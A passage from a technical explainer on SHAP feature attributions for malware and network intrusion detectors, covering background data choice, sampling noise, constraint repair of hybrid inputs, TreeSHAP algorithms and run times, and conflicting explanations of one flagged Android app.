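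The remaining proposals change the model. Chen and colleagues suggest rewriting it in terms of independent underlying factors, for which the two value functions agree, but nobody has such a list of factors for Windows programs. They also replaced the lasso in their gene study with an elastic net, a linear model that shares weight among correlated features. With the elastic net, interventional SHAP recovered about as many of the relevant genes as conditional SHAP had with the lasso. Fitting the elastic net took seconds, while the preparation for conditional SHAP took six hours on a laptop. For boosted trees, *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations* proposes training several models and averaging their interventional SHAP values, so that no single arbitrary choice of feature dominates. The average is more stable, but it can assign importance to a feature that the deployed detector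 never uses.

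## How the choice of background data changes an explanation

Interventional SHAP divides up the difference between a file's score and the average score of the background data, so a different background can change the explanation even if the detector and the file stay the same. The two-permission detector illustrates this. It scores an app 0.9 if the app requests both SEND_SMS and READ_PHONE_STATE, and 0.1 otherwise. The app to explain requests both.

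Suppose one analyst uses benign apps as the background. Half of them request READ_PHONE_STATE and none request SEND_SMS. Another analyst uses malicious apps, all of which request SEND_SMS and half of which request READ_PHONE_STATE.

| | Benign background | Malware background |
|---|---|---|
| $v$(none) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| $v$(SEND_SMS) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| $v$(READ_PHONE_STATE) | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| $v$(both) | 0.9 | 0.9 |
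| Attribution of SEND_SMS | 0.6 | 0 |
| Attribution of READ_PHONE_STATE | 0.2 | 0.4 |

Adding SEND_SMS to the benign apps raises the score of those that already request READ_PHONE_STATE, so the average score rises from 0.1 to 0.5. Adding READ_PHONE_STATE alone doesn't change the average, because none of the benign apps requests SEND_SMS. When the background is malware, every app already requests SEND_SMS, so adding it has no effect and its SHAP value is zero.

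The first analyst has learned that the detector scores this app higher than a typical benign app mainly because of SEND_SMS. The second has learned that it scores the app higher than typical malware from that collection entirely because of READ_PHONE_STATE. The detector still uses SEND_SMS, since the app would score only 0.1 without it, even though the second explanation gives that permission no credit. The total credit is 0.8 in the first explanation but 0.4 in the second, because the malware already scores 0.5 on average.

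### Many comparisons in one average

Merrick and Taly (2019), in *The Explanation Game*, prove that an interventional SHAP value is an average over comparisons with single reference examples:

$$\phi_i(x)=\mathbb{E}_{R}\bigl[\phi_i(x,R)\bigr]$$

Here $\phi_i(x,R)$ is the attribution of feature $i$ when $R$ is the only background example. For the app with both permissions, there are four possible references:

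| The reference app requests | SEND_SMS | READ_PHONE_STATE |
|---|---|---|
| neither | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| only READ_PHONE_STATE | 0.8 | 0 |
| only SEND_SMS | 0 | 0.8 |
| both | 0 | 0 |

The benign background contains the first two kinds in equal parts, so SEND_SMS gets (0.4 + 0.8)/2 = 0.6. An analyst who pools equal numbers of the benign apps and the malware gets 0.3 for each permission. The two permissions then look equally important, although they are not against either background alone.

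Attributions with opposite signs can cancel out when they are averaged over the references. Merrick and Taly trained a LightGBM model to predict hourly bike rentals and explained a prediction of 210 rentals. The hour of the day had an average attribution of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest attribution, ignoring signs, in more than 60% of the comparisons with a single reference. They suggest clustering the references by the attributions they produce and reporting an average for each cluster. In a model that predicts who earns more than $50,000 a year, education had an average attribution of −0.01 for one person, but −0.47 in a cluster with 2.1% of the references. More than half of the references were in another cluster, where all attributions were close to zero because those people resembled the person whose prediction was being explained.

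Merrick and Taly advise choosing the question before choosing the reference inputs. In one of their examples, a model rejected a loan application with a predicted default risk of 0.28. When the application was compared with all applications, the applicant's credit score, income and debt-to-income ratio each had an attribution of 0.00. When it was compared only with accepted applications, their attributions were 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts had the largest attribution in both comparisons (0.10 and 0.11), but only the second shows that the other three features also count against the applicant.

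An analyst who has to justify an alert will usually want benign files as the background. If the file is an installer, benign installers are a better choice, because a comparison with all benign software may mostly highlight features common to installers. Other malware suits a narrower question, such as why one sample scores higher than the rest of its family.

### What the usual choices mean for permissions and counts

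*Local Additive Feature Attribution* lists all zeros, feature means and training samples among the common references, along with references designed for one kind of data, such as a blurred version of an image. Blurring has no clear equivalent for executables, so malware analysts mostly use the general-purpose references.

An **all-zeros** background suits permissions better than counts, because zero counts describe a program with no sections, imports or strings, which could hardly run. Zeros also prevent SHAP from giving credit to anything the file lacks. For example, a detector may give higher malware scores to files without a digital signature, but a column that is 0 for unsigned files gets no credit when the reference is also 0. The same column could get a lot of credit if the background were mostly signed benign files. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods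 (2025)* reviews earlier comparisons of baselines for neural networks. One found zeros unreliable, and another tried zeros, noise, blurred images and other baselines without finding a best one.

Using feature means as the background turns yes/no columns into fractions. If 10% of apps request SEND_SMS and 20% request READ_PHONE_STATE, the reference row is (0.1, 0.2). A decision tree that splits at 0.5 treats both entries as 0, so the means give the same explanation as all zeros. A mean count can be far from every file's actual count. If nine files have 10 strings each and a tenth has 10,010, the mean is 1,010. The mean of several byte histograms still adds up to 1, but it blends packed and unpacked programs and may resemble neither.

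A **random sample** avoids this problem because every row comes from a real file, but its mix of files depends on how the dataset was collected. If half of the dataset is malware, about half of the sample will be too, whatever the share of malware on the computers that the detector protects. Drawing each column's value at random from its whole range is much worse. In Merrick and Taly's income model, this gave almost all the credit to capital gains (−0.79), because nearly every artificial reference had some and the person whose prediction was being explained had none. Over 90% of the people in the dataset also had none.

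For larger problems, the SHAP library's documentation suggests using cluster centres or a single reference as background data. The k-means algorithm groups the training rows and represents each group by its centre. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* how the library then rounds each entry in a centre to the nearest value that occurs in its column. Permissions become 0 or 1 again and each count is one that occurs in some file, but the row as a whole may not match any real file. KernelSHAP gives larger clusters more weight, while Permutation SHAP, another estimator in the library, weights all centres equally, so the same centres can represent different populations depending on the estimator.

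If the background comes from **one class only**, the explanation always compares the app with that class, as in the benign and malware examples above. Features that are common in that class then get little credit when the app shares them. For example, if every benign app in the background requests a permission and the flagged app requests it too, that permission gets no credit.

Path-dependent TreeSHAP can explain tree detectors without a separate background, because it uses the training counts stored in the trees. According to the SHAP documentation, the library's automatic setting chooses this variant if the user supplies no background data, and interventional SHAP otherwise. Leaving out one argument therefore changes the value function. The user also can't choose which question the explanation answers, since the counts reflect whatever mixture of malware and benign files the developers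 trained on.

The order of the splits also affects the attributions. In the earlier example with 100 apps, 10 requested both permissions, 10 only READ_PHONE_STATE and 80 neither. Suppose a tree trained on these apps tests READ_PHONE_STATE first and SEND_SMS second. Half of the apps on the first "yes" branch request SEND_SMS, so $v$(READ_PHONE_STATE) is 0.50, while $v$(SEND_SMS) is 0.26. The attributions are 0.24 for SEND_SMS and 0.48 for READ_PHONE_STATE. Interventional SHAP with the same apps ranked the two permissions the other way round, with 0.40 for SEND_SMS and 0.32 for READ_PHONE_STATE.

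### Noise from a small sample

A random background is only an estimate of the population it comes from. Merrick and Taly calculate a 95% confidence interval from the single comparisons, where $s$ is the standard deviation of a feature's attributions over $N$ references:

$$\bar\phi_i\pm\frac{1.96\,s}{\sqrt N}$$

In the two-permission example with benign apps, the attribution of SEND_SMS is 0.4 for half of the references and 0.8 for the other half, so $s$ is 0.2. With 100 references, the interval is 0.60 ± 0.04, which is narrow enough to rank SEND_SMS first. In the bike model, 100 references gave an interval from −36 to 15 for the hour of the day, so even the sign was uncertain. Using the whole test set as references narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1.

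Rare features cause a different problem. A string that occurs in 1% of benign apps has a 37% chance of being absent from a random sample of 100. If the sample and the flagged app both lack the string, its attribution is exactly zero, and the formula gives it an interval of zero width. Detectors such as Drebin have hundreds of thousands of rare features.

Hwang and colleagues measured how much feature rankings depend on the background sample. They used KernelSHAP with five random backgrounds of 100 rows to explain a fixed model's predictions for 9,000 borrowers, each described by ten features. The model was an FT-Transformer, a neural network for tabular data. The top feature differed in 42.9% of comparisons between two runs, and the set of top three features differed in 49%, or 19% when the backgrounds had 1,600 rows. Ten features have only 1,024 coalitions and KernelSHAP could evaluate them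 all, so the changes very probably came from the background. The attributions moved little, but several were so close together that small changes reordered them.

Some datasets are less noisy. The leading feature differed in only 4.4% of comparisons on a smaller credit dataset and 5.9% on a diabetes dataset. On medical data with 278 features, it differed in 36% to 38% of comparisons, but KernelSHAP could evaluate only a fraction of the coalitions there, which also adds noise. None of these models detects malware, but an analyst who uses 100 random files as background data for a detector with thousands of features should still repeat the calculation with other files before relying on the order of the top features.

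A larger background reduces the noise but takes more computation. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression (2024)* instead proposes kernel thinning, which selects a small subset that represents the full data better than a random sample of the same size. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, kernel thinning lowered the disagreement about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0% on the large credit dataset, but it was slightly worse than random sampling on the two smaller datasets.

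Using cluster centres as background data gave nearly the same explanation in every run, but it often differed from the one given by the full training set. For a decision tree on the large credit dataset, the top three features differed from the full-data result in 89% of cases with cluster centres, compared with 6% with random samples of the same size. An analyst who checked only whether repeated runs agreed would have preferred the cluster centres.

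Another option is to use background rows that resemble the case being explained. *Explaining Deep Learning-based Anomaly Detection in Energy Consumption Data (2025)* compared such rows with random ones. Similar rows reduced the variability of KernelSHAP explanations by 35.7% on data from a medical clinic, but results for a retail store were mixed, with a statistically significant reduction for only one SHAP variant. Some of the gain may arise because similar rows leave a smaller difference in prediction for SHAP to explain. If every background row were identical to the case, all the attributions would be zero and would not vary.

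### Repairing impossible network flows

When features depend on each other, even a background of real files produces hybrids that differ from real files. Some of these hybrids are easy to recognise in network data. A network flow is a series of packets between two machines, and detectors use features such as its protocol, duration and packet lengths. A hybrid could take its mean packet length from one flow and its maximum from another, making the mean higher than the maximum.

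El-Mahmoud, Rivas and colleagues (2026), in *Protocol-Aware Auditing of Domain-Blind Feature Attribution in Network Intrusion Detection*, wrote four kinds of rules for such data:

- Each value must be allowed, so durations can't be negative and a flow has exactly one protocol.
- Related statistics must be in order, with the maximum at least as large as the mean and the mean at least as large as the minimum.
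- Fields that belong to one protocol must be zero under any other. A UDP flow, for example, has no TCP flags.
- Calculated fields must match their sources, so a stored range has to equal the maximum minus the minimum.

The repair procedure enforces the rules in a fixed order before the detector scores the input. Suppose a UDP hybrid has packet lengths with a minimum of 60, a mean of 400, a maximum of 100 and a standard deviation of 500, along with three TCP flags and a stored range of 1,400. If the procedure restores the order by sorting, the minimum, mean and maximum become 60, 100 and 400. It then lowers the standard deviation to the new range of 340, sets the TCP flags to zero and replaces the stored range with 340. If the maximum of 100 was a known value from the flow being explained, the repair has changed it to 400. Repaired KernelSHAP therefore uses a new value function in which a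 known feature doesn't always keep its value.

The paper applies this idea differently to each method. For LIME, it draws the protocol and other discrete values from training data, adds random noise to the continuous values and repairs the resulting copies. For SHAP, it uses benign training flows as the background. It repairs the hybrids in KernelSHAP, but makes no repairs for TreeSHAP or DeepSHAP, a version for neural networks. For IG and for DeepLIFT, which traces differences in a network's internal activations back to the inputs, it replaces the all-zero reference with a training flow whose score is close to the decision threshold. Its version of IG also switches discrete features from one value to the other, so that no input is half TCP and half UDP.

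El-Mahmoud and colleagues prove that a method that queries only inputs that obey the rules explains two detectors identically if the detectors give the same outputs for all such inputs. For IG, the gradients must match as well. Querying unrealistic inputs leaves explanations open to manipulation.

They compared the standard and protocol-aware versions on four public datasets with a neural network, a random forest and XGBoost. To measure faithfulness, they replaced the top-ranked features with their means and correlated the size of the attributions with the resulting drop in score. A positive correlation means that features with larger attributions tended to matter more. For LIME, the correlation changed sign between the two versions in five of 12 comparisons, including all four with the neural network. One of those four improved, from −0.05 to 0.20. The other three fell below zero, with the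 largest drop from 0.49 to −0.30.

The table gives the neural network's correlations, averaged over the four datasets:

| Method | Standard | Protocol-aware |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.63 | 0.62 |
| IG | 0.57 | 0.43 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.51 | 0.54 |
| LIME | 0.28 | −0.07 |

IG and DeepLIFT swapped ranks, while SHAP stayed first. This slightly favors SHAP, but it doesn't show that repair is unimportant for SHAP, because the paper does not specify whether KernelSHAP or the unrepaired DeepSHAP produced these scores. The comparison also changes the sampling, the references and the repair together, so it can't show which of them changed a result.

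The lower correlations don't show that the protocol-aware explanations are worse, because the faithfulness measure inserts mean values, which can break the rules that the repair enforces. *Back to the Baseline (2025)* proves that the replacement value can determine which method scores best on such a test, even for a linear model. Setting a feature to zero removes its weight times its value from the score, so methods that rank features by this product, including IG, do best. When the replacement is random noise, the methods that do best use only the gradient, which for a linear model is the weight.

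On two datasets, standard LIME found the same top features in every run, while the protocol-aware version lowered the average overlap between runs from 1.00 to 0.575. El-Mahmoud and colleagues emphasise this drop, but on the other two datasets the protocol-aware version raised the overlap in all six cases, from an average of 0.31 to 0.58. Standard LIME's perfect repeatability on the first two datasets seems to come from how it samples its copies.

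The choice of reference also affects how well methods agree. The protocol-aware versions of IG and DeepLIFT use the same rule for choosing a reference, and their rankings had correlations above 0.91 on two datasets and 0.971 on a third. When methods use different references, some of their disagreement comes from the references themselves. Using the same reference removes that source of disagreement, but both methods can still be wrong.

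### What counts as a valid malware file

Some of these rules have counterparts in malware data. The entries of a byte histogram must add up to 1, and if a file has no signature, the columns that describe the signature should be empty. In Drebin's Android data, a permission should be listed as used only if a call that needs it also appears. An analyst could repair hybrids to follow these rules, or treat the related columns as one feature so that they always come from the same file.

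Rules that go beyond simple arithmetic are harder to write. Mohseni and colleagues trace links between a Windows file's features to packing, compilers and the habits of malware families, but no specification lists these links. Malware also breaks the rules of its file format, and a detector may use EMBER2024's columns for parsing warnings as evidence. Repairing every malformed header would remove that evidence from the hybrids and make them more regular than the malware the detector receives in practice.

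El-Mahmoud and colleagues describe two requirements beyond obeying the rules, but they tested neither. An input should be plausible given real data, and someone should be able to produce it from a real network recording. For malware, a plausibility test could reject the unusual files that analysts most need to understand. A researcher can produce a real file with one added Android permission by editing the manifest and rebuilding the app. For a hybrid EMBER row, the researcher would need one program whose bytes match the histogram, whose text matches the string counts and whose imports fall into the right hash bins. Even if such a program exists, it may not run or do anything malicious.

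## What SHAP costs on trees, neural networks and long programs

The Shapley formula sums over every coalition of features, and $n$ features have $2^n$ coalitions. At a billion coalitions a second, 54 features would take seven months, and each further feature would double the time. For the 2,381 columns in the second version of EMBER, the number of coalitions has 717 digits. An exact calculation therefore has to exploit the structure of the detector. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg, Erion and Lee introduced in 2018, does this for decision trees. For most neural networks, analysts have to use estimates.

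### How TreeSHAP avoids listing coalitions

The score of a tree ensemble is the sum of one leaf value from each tree. Shapley values are also additive, so TreeSHAP can treat each leaf as a separate game that returns the leaf's value if the file reaches that leaf and zero otherwise. Only the features on the path to the leaf affect this game. All other features get a Shapley value of zero and can be left out without changing the rest. In a tree of depth six, each game therefore involves at most six features, however many the dataset has.

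For the path-dependent version, take the earlier tree, which tests READ_PHONE_STATE first. Of its 100 training apps, 20 request that permission, and half of those also request SEND_SMS. The leaf for apps with both permissions has the value 0.9. A coalition's value in this leaf's game is 0.9 times one factor for each feature on the path:

- For a known feature, the factor is 1 if the app goes towards the leaf at that split and 0 if it doesn't.
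- For a missing feature, the factor is the share of training apps that went towards the leaf, which is 0.2 for READ_PHONE_STATE and 0.5 for SEND_SMS.

The coalition values for an app with both permissions are therefore 0.09 with neither feature known, 0.18 with only SEND_SMS, 0.45 with only READ_PHONE_STATE, and 0.9 with both. Applying the Shapley formula to each leaf gives the same totals as before:

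| Leaf | Value | READ_PHONE_STATE | SEND_SMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| No READ_PHONE_STATE | 0.1 | −0.08 | 0 |
| READ_PHONE_STATE without SEND_SMS | 0.1 | 0.02 | −0.03 |
| Both permissions | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.27 |
| Sum | | 0.48 | 0.24 |

A path with 30 different features would still have more than a billion coalitions. TreeSHAP doesn't list these either, because a coalition's weight in the Shapley formula depends only on its size. It is enough to keep one running total for each size:

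1. At the root, the list of totals contains a single 1, for the empty coalition.
2. At a split on a new feature, every total contributes to two new ones. If the feature stays missing, the size is unchanged and the total is multiplied by the training share. If it becomes known, the size goes up by one and the factor is 1 or 0.
3. If the path tests a feature again, the algorithm removes that feature's earlier factors and puts in the combined ones.
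4. At the leaf, the algorithm takes each feature in turn, removes its factors from the list, and averages the remaining totals with the Shapley weights. It multiplies the result by the leaf's value and by the difference between the feature's known and missing factors.

For the leaf with both permissions, the list grows from (1) to (0.2, 1) and then to (0.1, 0.7, 1). Removing READ_PHONE_STATE leaves (0.5, 1), which averages 0.75. Knowing this feature raises its factor by 0.8, from 0.2 to 1, so its share is 0.75 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.54, as in the table.

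*Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu, 2026) treats such a list as the coefficients of a polynomial with one factor per feature, so a path with 30 features needs only 31 coefficients. In a tree of depth $D$, a leaf has up to $D$ features to remove, and removing each one takes up to $D$ steps. With $T$ trees of $L$ leaves each, the number of steps per file is therefore proportional to $TLD^2$, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* also states. For 100 trees of depth six with 64 leaves each, this comes to about 230,000 elementary steps. The formula doesn't depend on the number of columns.

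### The cost of background data

The interventional version of TreeSHAP compares the file with real background rows, using hybrids that take known features from the file and missing features from a background row. *From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) describes four cases for each split on the path to a leaf. If both the file and the background row go towards the leaf, the split imposes no condition. If only the file does, the feature must be known for the hybrid to reach the leaf. If only the background row does, the feature must be missing. If neither does, no hybrid can reach the leaf.

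Suppose that $k$ features must be known and $l$ must be missing. A leaf with value $w$ then adds the following amount to each feature that must be known:

$$\frac{w}{k\binom{k+l}{k}}$$

It subtracts the same expression, with $l$ in place of the first $k$, from each feature that must be missing. When the background app requests neither permission, the leaf for both permissions adds 0.45 to each permission's total. The other two leaves reduce both totals to 0.40, the result with the all-zero reference.

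The original algorithm repeats this for every pair of a file and a background row, so its running time grows with the product of the two counts. The running time of the path-dependent version grows only with the number of files.

In 2023, Zern and others processed the background once in advance, so that running time no longer depended on the number of explained rows multiplied by the number of background rows. Nadel and Wettenstein's algorithm, WOODELF, speeds this up further. Background rows that meet the same split conditions along the path to a leaf have the same effect on that leaf's contribution, so WOODELF only counts the rows with each pattern of conditions met. A path with six splits has at most 64 patterns, even if the background has millions of rows.

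They tested it on KDD Cup 1999, a dataset of network connections for intrusion detection. An XGBoost model with 100 trees of depth six scored 2,984,154 connections with 127 features, and the background dataset had 4,898,431 rows.

| Algorithm | Hardware | Time for all interventional values |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP library | CPU | 8 years (estimate) |
| GPUTreeSHAP | GPU | 3 months (estimate) |
| PLTreeShap, by Zern and others | CPU | 44 minutes |
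| WOODELF | CPU | 162 seconds |
| WOODELF | GPU | 16 seconds |

Most of the eight years comes from the size of the background set. With 100 background rows, the same estimate is 1.7 milliseconds per connection, which is already fast enough for most purposes. The practical gain is that an analyst can use the whole training set as background and avoid the noise of a small sample.

According to Nadel and Wettenstein, the SHAP library currently uses only the first 100 rows of a larger background dataset, without telling the user. If an analyst supplies 10,000 files as the background with all the benign ones first, the explanation compares the flagged file only with benign software.

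WOODELF is less suitable for deep trees because part of its preparation grows as $3^D$, where $D$ is the tree depth. That factor is 729 at depth 6 and about 43 million at depth 16.

### Faster and more stable path-dependent values

On the same network data, the SHAP library took 51 minutes to compute path-dependent values, or about one millisecond per connection, and WOODELF took 96 seconds on a CPU. *TreeGrad-Ranker* (2026) explains that another algorithm, Linear TreeShap, reduces the factor $D^2$ to $D$ by adding up the polynomials of all the leaves below a branch and then applying the Shapley weights once to the sum. However, rounding errors can ruin the result.

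Wettenstein and colleagues replace the coefficients with an integral. If each of the other features on a path is known with probability $p$, a feature's expected marginal contribution is a polynomial in $p$, and the average of that polynomial over all $p$ from 0 to 1 is the Shapley value. For READ_PHONE_STATE at the leaf with both permissions, the polynomial is 0.72 × (0.5 + 0.5$p$), and its average is again 0.54. Their algorithm evaluates the polynomial at eight fixed values of $p$. The result is exact for paths with up to 16 different features, and on deeper trees the error was too small to matter at the precision of the output.

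On 12 XGBoost models, the new algorithm was between 1.06 and 10.59 times as fast as TreeSHAP on a CPU, with a median of 3.84. With 10,000 trees and 784 features, the time for 1,000 explanations fell from 51.8 to 5.6 seconds. The XGBoost developers have merged the code for the release after version 3.2.0. The SHAP library uses XGBoost's own code to compute path-dependent values for XGBoost models, so its users will get the faster algorithm when they update XGBoost.

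Stability may matter more than speed for detectors with very deep trees, such as random forests without a depth limit. Wettenstein and colleagues found that TreeSHAP becomes unstable beyond a depth of 32. *QuadraSHAP* (2026), which also uses numerical integration, tested trees of depth 100 on text data. The SHAP library's attributions missed their required total by about a billion. The new method's attributions were correct to within rounding error, and it ran 15 to 30 times faster. An analyst can detect this failure by comparing the sum of the attributions with the difference in score.

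### Why neural networks need estimates

No similar shortcut works for neural networks in general. Nadel and Wettenstein cite proofs that calculating a neural network's exact SHAP values is #P-hard, which means it is at least as hard as counting the inputs that make an arbitrary logical formula true. Nobody has an efficient algorithm for that. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) lists the models that do have efficient exact methods, including linear models, tree ensembles and Gaussian processes.

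The cost of SHAP also depends on the value function. Van den Broeck and others found that if the features are independent, conditional SHAP is as hard to compute as the model's average output, which is easy for a decision tree. With even a simple form of dependence between the features, exact conditional SHAP can be intractable even for trivial models. Path-dependent TreeSHAP avoids this difficulty only because it uses the tree's own counts in place of the true conditional distribution.

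KernelSHAP works for any detector. It scores the hybrids for a sample of coalitions and fits a linear model that predicts a coalition's value from the features in it. The coefficients are the attributions. In the regression, a coalition $S$ has the weight

$$\pi(S)=\frac{n-1}{\binom{n}{|S|}\,|S|\,(n-|S|)}$$

The weight is infinite for the empty and the full coalition, so the regression must fit their scores exactly. For the two-permission detector with the all-zero reference, this fixes the constant at 0.1 and the sum of the attributions at 0.8. Each permission alone scores 0.1, which pulls both attributions towards zero with equal weight, so the best fit is 0.4 for each. The regression gives the exact Shapley values if it includes every coalition, and an estimate if it includes only a sample of them.

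By default, the SHAP library uses $2n + 2{,}048$ coalitions for $n$ features, or 6,810 for 2,381 features. With a single reference, the detector has to score 6,810 hybrids for one file. With 100 background rows it has to score 681,000, which takes about seven seconds at 100,000 rows a second. The count is lower if some of the file's columns match every background row, because the library leaves those columns out.

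Even 6,810 coalitions are a small sample, because the 2,381 columns form more than 2.8 million pairs and KernelSHAP can test very few of them directly. Newer estimators choose the coalitions more carefully or fit an easily explained model to the value function. *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* cites examples of both.

DeepSHAP needs much less computation because it passes differences from a reference backwards through the network. It can be inexact even for networks of linear and ReLU layers with a single baseline, although *Local Additive Feature Attribution* describes it as exact for them. A ReLU unit replaces negative numbers with zero. For the function max(0, $x_1+x_2-1$), with the input (1, 2) and a baseline of zeros, the Shapley values are 0.5 and 1.5. The usual DeepSHAP rule instead divides the output of 2 in proportion to the inputs and gives 0.67 and 1.33. More background data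 won't remove this error.

### Measured run times

Four studies timed SHAP on security detectors. Warnecke and colleagues used neural networks for Android apps and PDF files. *Can We Trust Your Explanations?* (Fan, Wei and colleagues, 2020) used random forests for Android malware. *A Self-Explainable Deep Architecture for Security Applications* (Shreekumar, Syu and colleagues, 2026) compared SHAP with XSEC, the paper's own neural network, which explains its predictions as it makes them. El-Mahmoud and colleagues timed SHAP in their protocol-aware audit of network detectors.

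The table gives seconds per explanation. Shreekumar and colleagues report totals for whole test sets, so the times in their row are estimates based on an assumed test set of 2,000 PDF files, a fifth of the dataset.

| Study | Detector | SHAP | LIME | IG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnecke and colleagues | Android, Drebin features | 9.1 | 0.031 | 0.11 |
| Warnecke and colleagues | Android, program instructions | 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
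| Warnecke and colleagues | PDF, 135 features | 0.43 | 0.028 | 0.00005 |
| Fan and colleagues | Android, random forest | 0.1–4.5 | 0.5–1.6 | – |
| Shreekumar and colleagues | PDF, 135 features | 0.20 | 0.097 | 0.005 |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | Network, neural network | 0.065 | 0.092 | 0.0007 |
| El-Mahmoud and colleagues | Network, XGBoost | 0.0001 | 0.123 | – |

The studies used different hardware and settings, so comparisons are safest within a row. IG was faster than SHAP in every row that has both, but the size of the gap depends on how the researchers measured it. On PDF files, IG was about 8,000 times faster in Warnecke and colleagues' study and 37 times faster in Shreekumar and colleagues' study. Warnecke's group ran IG on many files at once, which lowers its time per file. They also left out the time SHAP and LIME need to create and score the altered copies, which makes these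 two methods look faster than they are. Shreekumar's group explained one file at a time, so their figure is a better guide to the wait for a single explanation.

Shreekumar and colleagues also timed explanations of a classifier for families of Windows malware, after reducing its 2,381 columns to 100. SHAP took 1,872 seconds for the test set, IG took 21 and XSEC took 6.6. With all the columns, KernelSHAP would by default use three times as many coalitions, and its regression would have 24 times as many unknowns. XSEC avoids most of this computation, but an analyst can't apply it to an existing detector.

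SHAP was much faster than Anchor and LORE, which explain a prediction with if-then rules, in Fan and colleagues' tests on ten datasets. SHAP took less than three seconds per app on nine datasets and 4.5 seconds on the other, while Anchor and LORE took between 52 and 216 seconds per app and nearly two months in total. Fan and colleagues write that SHAP's run time hardly changes with dataset size, but their own figures for it vary 45-fold. They used the general-purpose version of SHAP, although TreeSHAP could have explained the random forests.

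Repairing impossible network flows makes SHAP much slower. In El-Mahmoud and colleagues' audit, it raised the time for SHAP from 65 to 829 milliseconds on the neural network, from 14 to 249 milliseconds on the random forest, and from 0.1 milliseconds to two seconds on XGBoost. The 20,000-fold increase on XGBoost most likely comes from a switch from TreeSHAP to KernelSHAP, the only version with repairs, but the paper doesn't specify which version it used.

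### Short run times on long programs

The 4.5 seconds for Android instructions look surprisingly low. This detector reads an app's whole sequence of instructions, and the longest apps have about 520,000. For an app of that length, KernelSHAP would use 1,042,048 coalitions by default. The table for the regression would have more than 500 billion entries and wouldn't fit in the memory of an ordinary server.

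Warnecke and colleagues don't report how many coalitions they used for SHAP, but they used 500 altered copies for LIME and LEMNA. Their SHAP runs took slightly longer on code snippets of 50 tokens (5.0 seconds) than on whole apps. If the number of coalitions had grown with the number of instructions, the apps should have taken far longer. Repeated runs on the same app also had less than 1% of their 50 top-ranked instructions in common. The most plausible reason for the short run time on apps is therefore that they used too few samples, though the average app may be much shorter than the longest ones.

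Computing the gradient for an average app took 0.011 seconds, which is roughly how long it takes to score one. At that speed, scoring a million coalitions would take about three hours even with a single reference, not counting the regression. IG took 64 gradient steps regardless of the app's length and finished in 0.69 seconds. LEMNA averaged 690 seconds with only 500 altered copies, and took about an hour for the longest app.

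A fair timing would increase the number of coalitions until the top-ranked instructions stopped changing and report the time at that point.

### How many files an analyst can explain

For a tree-based detector, an analyst can explain every alert and every file in a large test set. At one millisecond per file, 100,000 explanations take less than two minutes. Repeating them with several background samples, or after each retraining, still takes little time.

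At 9.1 seconds per app, KernelSHAP would need ten and a half days for the same 100,000 files, plus the time to score the hybrids. That speed is acceptable for alerts that a person will read anyway, since reading one takes longer than calculating the explanation. It is too slow to explain a whole dataset, so an analyst who wants to know what a neural network has learned would have to work with a sample of a few thousand files. Repeating each explanation five times to check its stability would cut that sample to a fifth.

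On programs with hundreds of thousands of instructions, KernelSHAP with enough coalitions is practical only for single cases. The analyst can reduce the computation by treating each function as one player. An app with 500 functions would need 3,048 coalitions by default, which would take about 34 seconds at 0.011 seconds per coalition with a single reference. The analyst would then see which functions are suspicious, but would have to read their code to find out what they do.

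## One Android app explained by five methods

Fan and colleagues used five methods to explain why a detector had flagged one Android app as malware. LIME gave the permission READ_SMS, which lets an app read text messages, a weight of +0.0110, meaning that it counted towards the malware verdict. But SHAP gave it a value of −0.0854, the largest in its explanation, meaning that it counted against the verdict.

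| Method | Explanation of the same verdict |
|---|---|
| LIME | getSubscriberId +0.0234, BOOT_COMPLETED +0.0181, getDeviceId +0.0133, READ_SMS +0.0110, addView −0.0109 |
| SHAP | READ_SMS −0.0854, CHANGE_WIFI_STATE +0.0351, SEND_SMS −0.0296, getLine1Number +0.0261, getLastKnownLocation −0.0247 |
| LEMNA | READ_SMS +0.2553, SEND_SMS +0.2512, setContentView (pop-up window) +0.2243, getMetrics +0.2154, sendTextMessage +0.2150 |
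| Anchor | Has getSubscriberId and READ_PHONE_STATE; lacks onCreateView, onClick, getMetrics, loadUrl and setContentView (dialog) |
| LORE | Has getLine1Number and getCid; lacks loadData and GET_ACCOUNTS |

The functions getSubscriberId, getDeviceId and getLine1Number read numbers that identify the phone or its owner, while addView, getMetrics and setContentView have to do with the screen. LIME, SHAP and LEMNA return as many features as the analyst asks for, here five. Anchor and LORE return rules whose length the analyst can't set.

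### Explanations in the form of rules

Anchor looks for a rule, meaning a set of conditions that is enough to fix the detector's verdict. It scores altered copies of the app that all meet the conditions, and the rule is valid if the share of copies with the original verdict reaches a chosen level. Anchor then picks the valid rule that covers the largest number of altered copies. One input can have several valid rules, as *An Evaluation of Explanation Methods for Black-Box Detectors of Machine-Generated Text* (2024) points out.

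LORE uses a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters copies of the app and keeps the most suitable ones. This produces two groups of copies that resemble the app, one that gets the same verdict and one that gets a different verdict. LORE then trains a decision tree to separate the groups and turns the app's path through the tree into a rule.

The two rules for the example app have no feature in common, but both could be correct. Suppose a detector flags every app that sends texts to premium numbers and every app that tries to take full control of the phone. If an app does both, either behavior is enough for the verdict, so two correct rules can each name a different one. LIME and SHAP also give READ_SMS opposite signs, which is harder to reconcile because both methods seem to describe which way the permission pushes the score.

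### Possible reasons for the opposite signs

Fan and colleagues report the conflict but do not diagnose it. There are at least four possible causes.

**The app may not request READ_SMS.** LIME's weight can describe what the permission would do if it were present, while a SHAP value describes what the app's actual entry contributes. Suppose a linear detector adds 0.4 to the score of any app that requests READ_SMS, and half of the background apps request it. For an app that doesn't, LIME's weight is +0.4 but the SHAP value is 0.4 × (0 − 0.5) = −0.2, and both are correct. Similarly, in the table, LEMNA gives getMetrics a positive weight although, according to Anchor's rule, the app doesn't call it. An analyst could check the app's manifest for READ_SMS to test this explanation.

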